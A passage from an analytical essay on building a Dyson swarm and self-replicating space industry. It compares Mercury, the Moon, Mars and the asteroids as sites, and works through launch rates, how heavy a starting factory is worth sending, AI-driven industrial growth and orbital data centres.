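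*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* also considers stranger methods. Machines could throw rock a few hundred metres up, where heavy satellites would catch it and carry away most of the heat. Sunlight pushing on one side of the planet could spin it until it broke apart, but this would take the Sun's entire output for about 11 years, so the swarm would have to be finished first. Antimatter explosions could blast rock away without launchers on the surface that could melt. The essay's assessment of most of these methods is pessimistic, and none has a worked-out design.

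Lighter collectors are a much better solution, because a full swarm would then need far less than half of Mercury. A swarm made of the lightest film that can orbit at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ kg of material, roughly the top 150 metres of the planet. Lifting it over 30 years would take 3 × 10¹⁷ watts, only twice the sunlight that already falls on Mercury. If the lifting also produced that much waste heat and the refining happened in orbit, the average surface temperature would rise from about 440 K to 580 K, still below the 700 K that parts of Mercury already reach at noon.

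No one has made a working collector that light. Binder's plastic panels weigh about 100 grams per square metre, more than a hundred times as much. A swarm of panels that heavy would use just over 1% of Mercury's mass, and under the same assumptions the planet's surface would reach about 1,750 K. If only a tenth of the power became waste heat, the surface would reach roughly 1,000 K. The builders could also work more slowly, or move on to cold, scattered asteroids once Mercury became too hot.

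### Whether the plan breaks the laws of thermodynamics

Some critics in online discussions go further and claim that sending so much power to Mercury would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Heat doesn't flow by itself from a colder body to a hotter one, so mirrors and lenses can't focus sunlight to make a surface hotter than the Sun. If they could, a perpetual motion machine would be possible.

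The critics are right about mirrors aimed at Mercury. At most, mirrors could make the Sun fill the whole sky at every point on the planet. Mercury would then receive about 63 megawatts per square metre, or 4.7 × 10²¹ watts in total. This is more than twice the average power needed to lift the planet's material over 30 years, but 1/200 of the power the plan returns at its peak.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, each collector instead uses mirrors to focus sunlight on its own engine or solar cell, which turns part of the energy into useful work and sheds the rest as heat into cold space. The swarm then beams the useful part to Mercury, perhaps by laser or microwave. The second law does not limit how tightly a device can concentrate work. Laboratory lasers heat small targets to millions of degrees using ordinary electricity, and could run equally well on solar panels. The plan therefore doesn't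 break the second law, and only the heat objection in the criticism is sound.

### A million tonnes that double every month

One forum calculation starts with a colony of 10⁹ kg, or a million tonnes. Mercury is about 14 orders of magnitude heavier, so the colony would have to double 48 times to reach the planet's mass. If it doubled every month, this would take four years.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed doubling time of one month. If doubling took a year, the four years would become 48. One month is longer than the energy-limited doubling time in Binder's power-system design, but much shorter than his estimate of about a year for a complete automated economy.

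The calculation begins with a million tonnes already on Mercury. Getting that much there would require at least 12 million tonnes in low Earth orbit. The calculation also assumes that the colony needs almost no imported parts. Its author explicitly leaves out the problem of heat and suggests that mining many cold asteroids might avoid it.

Unless the plan dealt with it, heat would stop the colony from doubling every month long before Mercury was gone. In the final month, the colony would have to lift half of the planet, which takes nearly 5 × 10²³ watts. Even if only a tenth of that power became heat, the surface would reach about 10,000 K.

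If the machines could instead work at 1,000 K and produced as much heat as the energy they used to lift material, the colony would double every month for about 30 months before reaching the heat limit. By then it would have launched around 10¹⁸ kg, and it could launch 1.5 × 10¹⁹ kg a year from then on. The lightest full swarm would be ready a little under five years from the start. Launching half of Mercury would take about 11,000 years. The forum estimate is therefore nearly right for a very thin swarm, if monthly doubling is possible. For taking the planet apart, it is wrong by a factor of thousands.

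### Mercury, the Moon and the asteroids compared

The last column of the table applies Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions to other places. It gives the time that one of their collectors, orbiting at each place's distance from the Sun, would take to supply as much energy as was used to mine, refine and launch its material.

| Source | Mass (kg) | Escape speed (km/s) | Energy to lift 1 kg (MJ) | Sunlight (W/m²) | Energy payback |
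|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4.3 | 9 | 9,000 | 3 days |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² | 2.4 | 3 | 1,360 | 17 days |
| Mars | 6.4 × 10²³ | 5.0 | 13 | 590 | 6 weeks |
| Asteroid belt | 2.4–3 × 10²¹ | up to 0.5 | up to 0.13 | about 190 | 4 months |
| Atira (one asteroid) | 4.1 × 10¹³ | 0.002 | almost none | 2,500 | 9 days |

The main advantage of asteroids is their low gravity. Half an hour of the sunlight falling on Atira, the asteroid in Jensen's plan, carries enough energy to pull the whole body apart. Mercury or the Moon would need over 300,000 years of sunlight. A small body also has more surface for its mass, so heat escapes more easily. Its factories can also float well apart from one another.

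But refining takes 81 megajoules per kilogram, nine times as much energy as leaving Mercury. Moving the work to an asteroid would save only about a tenth of the total energy, and sunlight in the asteroid belt is nearly 50 times weaker than at Mercury. In terms of energy, Mercury is therefore much better for anything that needs refined metal. Jensen avoids most of this energy use by melting asteroid rock into glass, which takes much less energy than separating out the metals.

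Another disadvantage of the asteroid belt is the distance between its bodies. The larger asteroids are typically about a million kilometres apart, and moving machinery between them can take months or years, so an industry spread across them could hardly share parts between sites. Ceres is the exception because an industry could stay there alone. It holds more than a third of the belt's mass and has enough material to build the lightest swarm at Mercury's distance almost 30 times.

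The Moon is closer to Earth, but Mercury has a much better supply of carbon. Shubov reports that 1 to 3% of Mercury's surface material is graphite, at least a hundred times the share of carbon in lunar soil, and that its polar craters hold at least nine billion tonnes of ice. Graphite could reduce metal ores and serve as electrodes for making aluminium. Mercury is about 70% metal, but nearly all its iron is in the core, and the crust is only around 1% iron. Armstrong and Sandberg, whose collectors are mainly iron, acknowledge that the first ones might need other materials. Aluminium would work, and the crust holds about 5 × 10²⁰ kg of it, some 15 times the mass of the lightest swarm.

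Asteroids vary more in composition. Jensen classes over 75% of them as carbonaceous, up to 17% as stony and 8% as metallic. The carbonaceous ones contain water and carbon compounds, which a lunar factory lacks. Metallic ones can supply nickel and iron that need little smelting, whereas a typical stony or carbonaceous asteroid is more than 80% oxides. The difficulty is that the carbon and the metal may be in different asteroids.

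### A swarm around Mars

Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, prefers Mars. Factories on the surface would make more than 5.5 billion satellites, and electromagnetic launchers would put them into orbit around the planet. The satellites' curved mirrors would direct sunlight to stations on Mars, which would convert 21% of it into electricity and beam the power to Earth. Construction could start by 2040. Within 50 years the swarm would supply as much power as the world used in 2019, which Smith puts at 18.35 terawatts.

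The satellites would orbit Mars, so this is a Dyson swarm only in a loose sense. It is also much smaller than the others, with an output of about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or one part in 20 trillion of what the Sun emits. Smith's paper gives the swarm's efficiency as 0.74 to 2.77% of the Sun's output. This may mean the share of the sunlight hitting the mirrors that arrives as electricity, because the swarm's power is far too small to be that percentage of the Sun's total output. Each satellite would supply about 3.3 kilowatts, so at that efficiency it would need between 200 and 760 square metres of mirror. The factories would have to launch three or four satellites every second for 50 years.

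Smith chooses Mars mainly because it is easier to reach and less harsh on machines. By Smith's figures, entering orbit takes a delta-v of 2.83 km per second at Mars and 12.58 at Mercury. A lander can also use the Martian atmosphere to slow down. Spacecraft have operated on the Martian surface for years, while none has made a soft landing on Mercury. The first deliveries could include solar cells or engines for the ground stations, because the stations need far fewer of these than there are satellites.

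Weak sunlight is a great disadvantage of Mars, though Smith overstates it. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and receives about 590 watts per square metre. Smith puts it at 1.88 times, apparently confusing its distance with the length of its year, and so gets only 387 watts. With the correct distance, a mirror at Mars needs 15 times the area of one at Mercury, rather than 23 times. Escaping from Mars also takes 40% more energy than escaping from Mercury, because Mars is larger. Smith treats launching from the two planets as about equally hard because their surface gravity is nearly the same.

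The worst feature of Mars for a seed is the 26-month wait between launch opportunities. But Mars has one advantage over the Moon, because its air is 95% carbon dioxide and can supply carbon anywhere on the planet.

### Where to start, and where to grow

The lightest seed that can become self-sustaining is probably one sent to the Moon, such as the 12-tonne seed in Metzger's plan, because people on Earth are close enough to steer the robots and replace parts. Jensen's asteroid seed is lighter but cannot keep growing by itself.

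A seed for Mercury would have to be much more complete. Machines there must survive days near 700 K and nights near 100 K, each lasting about 88 Earth days. Radio signals take about four to twelve minutes each way, and deliveries take months or years. Each tonne landed also requires at least twice as much mass in low Earth orbit as a tonne landed on the Moon with an ordinary hydrogen stage.

Mercury, however, allows the largest swarm. It has 4.5 times the mass of the Moon, more than a hundred times that of the asteroid belt, and by far the strongest sunlight. Mars is heavier, but its gravity well is deeper and its sunlight is a fifteenth as strong as Mercury's. The Moon, Mercury and Ceres each have more than enough mass for a swarm of the thinnest film, so the differences in mass matter mainly for heavier structures. Shubov imagines habitats for 10 quadrillion people, with 10¹⁹ tonnes of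 structure and machinery. That is three or four times the mass of the asteroid belt, so most of it would have to come from a planet or large moon.

Shubov reaches this total after about 50 doublings, which implies a starting mass of around 9,000 tonnes. Another passage uses ten times as much structure, which would imply a starting mass of about 90,000 tonnes for the same number of doublings. Both masses are far above those of the lunar designs, even though Shubov's factory has human operators and gets its most complicated machines from Earth until a late stage. Shubov expects that designing just the system for shaping and assembling parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. Advanced AI might shorten this kind of work the most.

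The best site for a small seed may differ from the best site for a large swarm. Shubov would begin on the Moon, make propellant there for ships to Mercury, and build the main industry on Mercury. Lunar factories could also make much of Mercury's equipment. If they supplied 95% of a 10,000-tonne shipment and the propellant to send it, only 500 tonnes would have to come from Earth. Getting those 500 tonnes to the Moon would take 2,750 tonnes in low Earth orbit, compared with 120,000 tonnes to send the whole shipment from Earth to Mercury.

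## What present launch rates imply for each size of seed

If all the world's rockets flew for one lunar project at their 2025 rate, launching a 12-tonne seed would take about two weeks at most, while launching a million-tonne seed would take thousands of years.

### Launch times for four seeds

BryceTech counted 2,712 tonnes launched in 2025, which is the base rate used here. Launching a million tonnes, before transport losses, would take about 370 years at that rate and about five weeks at ten million tonnes a year. Delivering one tonne to the Moon requires 5.5 tonnes in low Earth orbit with a single hydrogen stage, or ten tonnes with a cargo Starship and nine tankers. Each range in the table runs from the hydrogen-stage figure to the Starship figure.

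| Seed on the Moon | Mass in low Earth orbit (tonnes) | At the 2025 rate | At ten times the 2025 rate | At 1 million tonnes a year | At 10 million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tonnes | 66–120 | 9–16 days | 21–39 hours | 35–63 minutes | 3–6 minutes |
| 100 tonnes | 550–1,000 | 74–135 days | 7–13 days | 5–9 hours | 29–53 minutes |
| 10,000 tonnes | 55,000–100,000 | 20–37 years | 2–4 years | 20–37 days | 2–4 days |
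| 1,000,000 tonnes | 5.5–10 million | 2,000–3,700 years | 200–370 years | 5.5–10 years | 7–12 months |

These times depend on several assumptions:

- Every rocket in the world carries the seed, its landers or their propellant. With a tenth of the launches, each time would be ten times as long.
- The launch rate stays constant.
- Every lander works.
- All the propellant comes from Earth.
- The seed comes apart into pieces that fit on the landers.
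- The few days of travel to the Moon don't count.

The shortest times only express a share of the year's launches, since no rocket delivers anything in three minutes. A cargo Starship could land 100 tonnes, so a 12-tonne seed would need much the same ship as a 100-tonne one, with somewhat less propellant. Once Starship can land on the Moon, there will be little reason to shrink a seed below 100 tonnes.

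A constant launch rate is the least realistic assumption for the heavy seeds. If world upmass kept doubling every 2.2 years, as it did from 2020 to 2025, rockets could launch the 10,000-tonne seed in six to eight years and the million-tonne seed in 20 to 22. Growth in launch capacity matters far more for a large seed than any likely improvement in the landers.

Licensing would limit launches sooner. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), the US aviation regulator's approvals for Starship's launch sites allowed 145 launches a year in total. At ten launches per landing, that allows 14 or 15 landings a year, so delivering the 10,000-tonne seed would take about seven years and the million-tonne seed almost 700.

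Ships could also run short, because a cargo ship that lands without propellant for the return trip stays on the Moon. Delivering a million tonnes would use up 10,000 ships, which would take 27 years to build at the rate of about one Starship a day that SpaceX has discussed eventually reaching. Landers that refuelled on the Moon and flew again would remove this limit. Abandoned ships would have some value as refined steel, since the empty mass of 120 tonnes assumed earlier is more than the 100 tonnes of cargo each would carry.

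Forethought puts the current launch price at roughly $1,500 per kilogram to orbit and expects about $51 if each Starship can fly 25 times. If each tonne landed requires ten tonnes in orbit, launching a 100-tonne seed would cost $1.5 billion at the current price, a 10,000-tonne seed $150 billion, and a million-tonne seed $15 trillion. At $51 per kilogram, launching the million-tonne seed would cost about $510 billion, plus perhaps $300 billion for the ships left behind. None of these figures include the cost of designing and building the machinery.

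### How heavy a seed is worth waiting for

A heavier seed takes longer to launch but needs fewer doublings afterwards. Suppose that rockets deliver L tonnes a year and the industry starts work only when the whole seed M has landed. Adding one more tonne delays the start by 1/L years. It also saves about 1.44 × T/M years of growth, where T is the doubling time. The two effects balance at

M = 1.44 × L × T

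Beyond this mass, waiting for more equipment postpones the final result. At ten tonnes in orbit per tonne delivered, the best seed masses are:

| Launch rate | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 rate | 33 tonnes | 390 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes |
| Ten times the 2025 rate | 330 tonnes | 3,900 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes |
| 1 million tonnes a year | 12,000 tonnes | 140,000 tonnes | 720,000 tonnes |
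| 10 million tonnes a year | 120,000 tonnes | 1.4 million tonnes | 7.2 million tonnes |

At the 2025 launch rate, a 10,000-tonne seed is therefore too heavy even for an industry that doubles only every five years. At that rate, it makes sense only if the extra mass raises closure, for example by adding a chip plant, or if no lighter factory works.

In practice, the first machines could start work as soon as they landed, which makes a million-tonne seed look even stranger. If all the world's launch capacity, at the 2025 rate, supplied a lunar industry with full closure and a doubling time of one year, that industry would pass a million tonnes after about 11 years. With a doubling time of five years, it would take 45 years. Launching the million tonnes from Earth at the same rate would take 3,700 years.

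### A billion tonnes with full closure

A billion tonnes is about half the world's annual steel output. An industry of that mass would be large by ordinary standards, though tiny beside a Dyson swarm. The table shows how long four seeds would take to reach it if they could copy everything in them from the first day, which is optimistic for the 12-tonne seed. The launch times use Starship's ratio of ten to one.

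| Seed | Launch at the 2025 rate | Launch at 10 million tonnes a year | Growth, doubling every month | Growth, doubling every year | Growth, doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tonnes | 16 days | 6 minutes | 2.2 years | 26 years | 132 years |
| 100 tonnes | 4.4 months | 53 minutes | 1.9 years | 23 years | 116 years |
| 10,000 tonnes | 37 years | 4 days | 1.4 years | 17 years | 83 years |
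| 1,000,000 tonnes | 3,700 years | 1 year | 10 months | 10 years | 50 years |

For the two small seeds, launch hardly affects the timetable, even at the 2025 rate. If the 100-tonne seed doubled yearly, the whole process would take about 23 years and eight months, including a little over four months for launch. Making rockets thousands of times more productive would save less time than shortening the doubling time by a week.

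Launch time matters for a 10,000-tonne seed at the 2025 rate, but not at a million tonnes a year, when sending it would take about four days. For a million-tonne seed, launch time still matters at ten million tonnes a year. At a million tonnes a year, that seed would take a year to launch. If the industry then doubled every month, it would grow to a billion tonnes in less time than the launches took, and a 100-tonne seed would reach that size at nearly the same time. If the industry doubled every five years, the million-tonne seed would reach a billion tonnes 65 years sooner than the 100-tonne one.

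### A billion tonnes with 4% imported

Suppose 4% of every new tonne comes from Earth, the low end of the 1970s estimates. Growing from 100 tonnes to a billion would then take 40 million tonnes of imported parts. That means launching 400 million tonnes to low Earth orbit, at ten tonnes in orbit for each tonne delivered. The table shows how long this growth would take after the 100-tonne seed lands, assuming all launch capacity is used for imported parts and nothing wears out.

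| Launch rate | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 rate | 147,000 years | 147,000 years | 147,000 years |
| Ten times the 2025 rate | 15,000 years | 15,000 years | 15,000 years |
| 1 million tonnes a year | 400 years | 410 years | 480 years |
| 10 million tonnes a year | 41 years | 57 years | 137 years |
| No imports needed | 1.9 years | 23 years | 116 years |

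At the 2025 launch rate, the doubling time makes no visible difference, because the supply of parts limits the industry's growth practically all the time. An industry that could double every year would reach about 9,800 tonnes in less than seven years, after which the supply of parts would limit it to adding 6,800 tonnes a year.

At ten million tonnes of launches a year, the doubling time matters again. The industry that doubles every five years is nearly unaffected by its imports for the first century, and finishes only about 20 years later than it would with full closure. The industry that could double monthly takes 41 years instead of two because of its imports. For an industry to keep doubling all the way to a billion tonnes at this launch rate, its imported fraction would have to fall to about 0.7% if it doubles every five years, 0.14% if every year, and 0.012% if every month.

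Wear would make the 4% case worse. If a tenth of the industry wore out each year, spare parts would take up every delivery once the industry reached 250 million tonnes, and it would never reach a billion tonnes even with launches of ten million tonnes a year.

Launch rates could also grow during the wait. If the mass launched each year kept doubling every 2.2 years, it would take about 34 years to lift the 400 million tonnes. By then, rockets would be launching about 126 million tonnes a year, more than 12 times the highest rate Musk has predicted.

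### Growing industry on Earth first

The argument for waiting is that advanced AI would transform industry on Earth, including the rocket industry, before a small lunar factory had grown much. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought expects this to begin with AI making human workers more productive. AI systems would monitor factory workers through cameras and microphones, advise them as they worked, and reorganise whole firms. Forethought estimates a twofold gain from better individual work, a threefold gain from better-run organisations, and another twofold gain as office workers move to manual jobs. Together these would raise physical output about tenfold without any advance in robotics.

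A tenfold gain in rocket output would allow about 27,000 tonnes to be launched each year, enough to send a 10,000-tonne seed in two to four years. But the tenfold estimate comes from differences in productivity between existing workers and firms, so it does not show that launch pads could handle ten times as many rockets or that regulators would allow them to.

After that, growth depends on how quickly automated factories can copy themselves. Reaching Musk's ten million tonnes a year would take just under 12 doublings of the 2025 launch rate. If launch capacity grew only as fast as a fully automated economy, that would take about 12 years at Binder's benchmark of one doubling a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* gives two years per doubling for moderate saving, which would make it about 24 years. The shift from today's mix of industries would add several years.

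Growth would probably speed up. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled, based on how quickly costs have fallen in other industries. If the doubling time started at one year, 12 doublings would take between two and eight years. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, which matches the economy as a whole, the 12 doublings would take about five and a half years.

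Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* finds a doubling time of four to eight months using only methods that exist now or once existed. The gains come from removing offices and other things that only human workers need, running average plants more like the best ones, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and using more labour in place of machinery. For example, a 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but needed less capital per tonne of steel, which is better when robots make labour cheap.

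Binder also explains why much faster growth is hard to achieve. A factory produces nothing while robots are still building it, and the shorter the doubling time, the more growth the delay prevents. Suppose an industry's machines could double its mass in a month if new plant started work at once. If each new plant instead took six months to come into service, the doubling time would be 3.4 months. Making the machines twice as productive would cut it only to 2.6 months. The same arithmetic applies on the Moon, so a doubling time of one month there would need both very productive machines and very fast construction.

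Launch capacity can grow faster than the rest of the economy. Upmass rose nearly fivefold from 2020 to 2025, while the world economy grew slowly, because one company wanted to launch its own satellites. A country or company determined to send a large seed could likewise build the rockets first. Propellant supply would probably not prevent this. Forethought estimates that one Starship launch uses 4,500 tonnes of propellant, about a fifth of which is methane. The 100,000 launches for a million-tonne seed would burn roughly 100 million tonnes of methane, or between 3 and 4% of the world's current annual natural gas production.

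### A small seed now or a large one later

An early seed has to grow faster than launch capacity, or a later seed will overtake it. A 100-tonne seed with full closure that lands today can be compared, ten years later, with the seed that one year's launches could then deliver. This comparison assumes ten tonnes launched for each tonne delivered.

| Launch capacity doubles every | Later seed, after ten years | Early seed is ahead if it doubles at least every |
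|---|---|---|
| 3 years (the pace in 2025) | 2,700 tonnes | 25 months |
| 2.2 years (2020–2025) | 6,300 tonnes | 20 months |
| 1 year (a fully automated economy) | 280,000 tonnes | 10 months |

If the industry doubled every month, the early seed would be far ahead in every row, and waiting ten years would be a serious mistake. If it doubled every five years, the early seed would have grown to only 400 tonnes, and waiting would be better in every row. If it doubled every year, the early seed would have grown to about 100,000 tonnes. That would be well ahead of the later seed if launch capacity kept to its recent trend, but somewhat behind if launch capacity also doubled every year.

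The need for imports weakens the case for launching a seed early. If the industry that doubles yearly imported 4% of its mass, its growth in the tenth year alone would require launching about 20,000 tonnes, more than seven times the 2025 total. At 20%, it would require 100,000 tonnes. The first seed is also likely to have the lowest closure and the slowest growth, so the comparison makes it look better than it should.

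Waiting also improves the seed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and its conservative model gives more than three centuries' worth in a decade. Metzger and colleagues attributed much of the fall in seed mass since 1980 to three decades of progress. At a century per decade, waiting three years might bring another three decades' worth. A lighter seed with higher closure could easily be worth three doublings.

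But engineers can learn much of what they need to know only by running machines on the Moon. The same paper predicts slower progress in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, and lunar manufacturing is one of them. A million-tonne seed with an undiscovered fault in its bearings would waste up to ten million tonnes of launches. A small seed could reveal the fault with 1,000 tonnes of launches or less, so it might be worth sending even if its output never mattered.

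AI is likely to produce good seed designs while rockets are still scarce, which also favours starting with a small seed. Forethought expects AI to transform research before physical production, because thinking is easier to automate than manual work and AI systems are quicker to copy than factories. People on Earth could keep sending better designs to the Moon by radio, so an early factory could improve over time, provided it could make the new parts.

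An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* suggests that an early seed could also be lightened by making everything in it smaller. Many machines work faster when they are smaller, and the commenter estimates that an economy shrunk to a fifth of normal size in every dimension could double in about five weeks, then build full-sized equipment later. Shrinking a 10,000-tonne factory that much would reduce it to 80 tonnes. The commenter concedes that ovens and electric motors don't scale this way. Acid plants and smelting cells have the same problem, so the saving would be much smaller for a factory that mostly refines rock.

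Several countries or companies may be able to start an industry in space, and each would then have to consider what a rival would gain by going first. A one-year lead would make the leader's industry about 4,000 times larger than its rival's if both doubled every month, twice as large if they doubled every year, and only 15% larger if they doubled every five years. Fast growth would therefore give rivals a strong reason to launch as soon as they could, even if their seeds needed another year of testing.

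Sending both seeds is probably best unless launch capacity is extremely tight. The 12-tonne seed would need 2 to 4% of the mass launched worldwide in 2025, and a 100-tonne seed would need 20 to 37%. Neither would much delay a larger seed that had to wait for thousands of new rockets anyway.

### Orbital data centres

SpaceX would build everything for its nearest large project on Earth and launch it finished. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which assigns radio frequencies in the United States, approved the company's million Starmind satellites, orbital data centres that would run on nearly constant sunlight. Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists the deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, 10% by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

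The satellites' specifications give a fair idea of the tonnage. According to SpaceX's *Starmind*, the first model supplies its computers with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, at 70 kilowatts per ton. Each satellite should therefore weigh between 1.7 and 2.1 tonnes, and a million of them between 1.7 and 2.1 million tonnes. Meeting the deadlines would take the following launches:

| Period | Satellites | Tonnes a year | Multiple of 2025 upmass |
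|---|---|---|---|
| To November 2035 | 100,000 | 19,000–24,000 | 7–9 |
| November 2035 to November 2038 | 400,000 | 230,000–290,000 | 84–105 |
| November 2038 to November 2040 | 500,000 | 430,000–540,000 | 160–200 |

If each satellite lasted five years, maintaining the fleet would take another 340,000 to 430,000 tonnes a year. The deadlines only stop SpaceX from holding frequencies it doesn't use, so they are weak evidence that it will launch this much. Notebookcheck reports that the first prototypes should fly in early 2027.

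Forethought expects much heavier hardware. In its slow scenario, 18 Starships each fly every six days in 2031, and their 1,095 launches put about four gigawatts of computing into orbit. Forethought assumes 150 tonnes per launch, so the total is about 164,000 tonnes. That gives 24 kilowatts per tonne, a third of SpaceX's figure. At that ratio, a fleet with the same total power as a million Starmind satellites would weigh nearly five million tonnes.

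Forethought's fast scenario has more than 10,000 Starship launches in 2028, which no longer looks realistic given that SpaceX plans more than 100 flights a year by then. The slow scenario would still increase upmass 60-fold from 2025, more than enough to change which seeds are possible.

By the last licence deadline, SpaceX would be launching around half a million tonnes a year. That capacity could send a 10,000-tonne seed to the Moon in two to three months, but a million-tonne seed would take about 20 years. Data centres would pay for the factories, pads and experienced crews that a medium-sized seed needs, but not for the tankers and lunar landers, because satellites in low orbit don't need them.

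Forethought thinks that light carbon-fibre radiators could shed about 175 watts of heat per kilogram, compared with 13 for those on the International Space Station. At 13 watts per kilogram, radiators for the 1.7 megawatts used by the 1980 lunar factory would weigh about 130 tonnes, more than the factory itself. At 175, they would weigh about ten tonnes. A factory that ran hotter could use smaller radiators in either case, but its computers and motors would still need cooling.

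Whether data centres would crowd out a seed depends on launch prices. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of computing would cost $37.6 billion over five years on the ordinary power grid. Its estimate for orbit is $48.2 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, and $35 billion if they cost $100 and the hardware became somewhat lighter. Data centres would therefore stop buying launches if prices rose much above $100 per kilogram, unless power or permits on Earth were very hard to get. A government that wanted a seed could easily outbid them. At $200 per kilogram, landing 100 tonnes would take about $200 million of launches and $30 million for the ship. The $10 billion NASA may spend on lunar deliveries would then land more than 4,000 tonnes instead of about ten.

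That bargain requires SpaceX to sell launches. Forethought considers the company's rivals three to five years behind, so for a while SpaceX might control nearly all the cheap capacity and have its own satellites to launch. SpaceX also needs income soon, and a lunar factory would earn nothing for years. Kovac reports that in the quarter SpaceX announced in August 2026, its space business lost $542 million and its AI business lost $1.26 billion, with Starlink's profits covering most of the total. However, Forethought thinks chips may become scarcer than launches, which could leave spare room on Starships.

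Launch capacity also limits how far a fleet of finished satellites can grow. At 70 kilowatts per tonne, launching ten million tonnes a year would add 700 gigawatts of computing each year. If satellites lasted five years, the fleet would level off at about 3.5 terawatts, roughly the world's present average electricity use. Data centres could grow for a long time before reaching that limit, so they don't need lunar factories soon. An operator that wanted ten or a hundred times more would need local manufacture, because importing only processors would cut upmass by at least 90%.

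### A million tonnes for a city on Mars

Musk has often said that a self-sufficient city on Mars would need about a million tonnes of cargo. He means a city that could survive if ships from Earth stopped coming, and he usually gives the figure together with a population of about a million people. People tend to repeat the figure as though it were the mass of a seed.

Landing a tonne on Mars should take less mass in orbit than landing one on the Moon, because the Martian air does most of the braking. If a cargo Starship needed a delta-v of about 4.3 km per second from low Earth orbit, 100 tonnes of cargo would require about 480 tonnes of propellant, or five tankers. Each tonne landed would then require six tonnes in orbit, and the million tonnes would take 60,000 launches. Those launches would take about 2,200 years at the 2025 rate, six years at a million tonnes a year, and seven months at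 ten million. The ships could leave for Mars only every 26 months, so many would have to wait in orbit.

A million tonnes divided among a million settlers is one tonne of imported goods each. Everything that people have built on Earth, mostly out of concrete, gravel, brick and metal, comes to about 140 tonnes per person. To have as much, the settlers would have to make more than 99% of it from Martian material, and their buildings would also have to hold air and keep out radiation.

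Each person also uses about five kilograms of food, water and oxygen a day, or 1.8 tonnes a year. Without farming and recycling, a million people would use a million tonnes in less than seven months. A city must therefore keep reserves of everything its people need to survive until the next ship arrives, including medicines. A robot needs only power and spare parts, and it can be switched off until a missing part arrives.

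Transporting people is also harder. Many would want a way home, which requires propellant for the return trip, and people need safer ships than cargo does. Labour grows slowly in a human city because a child takes about twenty years to become a worker, whereas factories can build robots as fast as they build other machines.

For these reasons, the million-tonne figure is a poor guide to how heavy a robotic seed must be. Robots could also build much of the city before anyone moved in. If a 100-tonne seed worked on Mars and doubled every year without imports, it would pass a million tonnes after about 13 years, or six launch windows.
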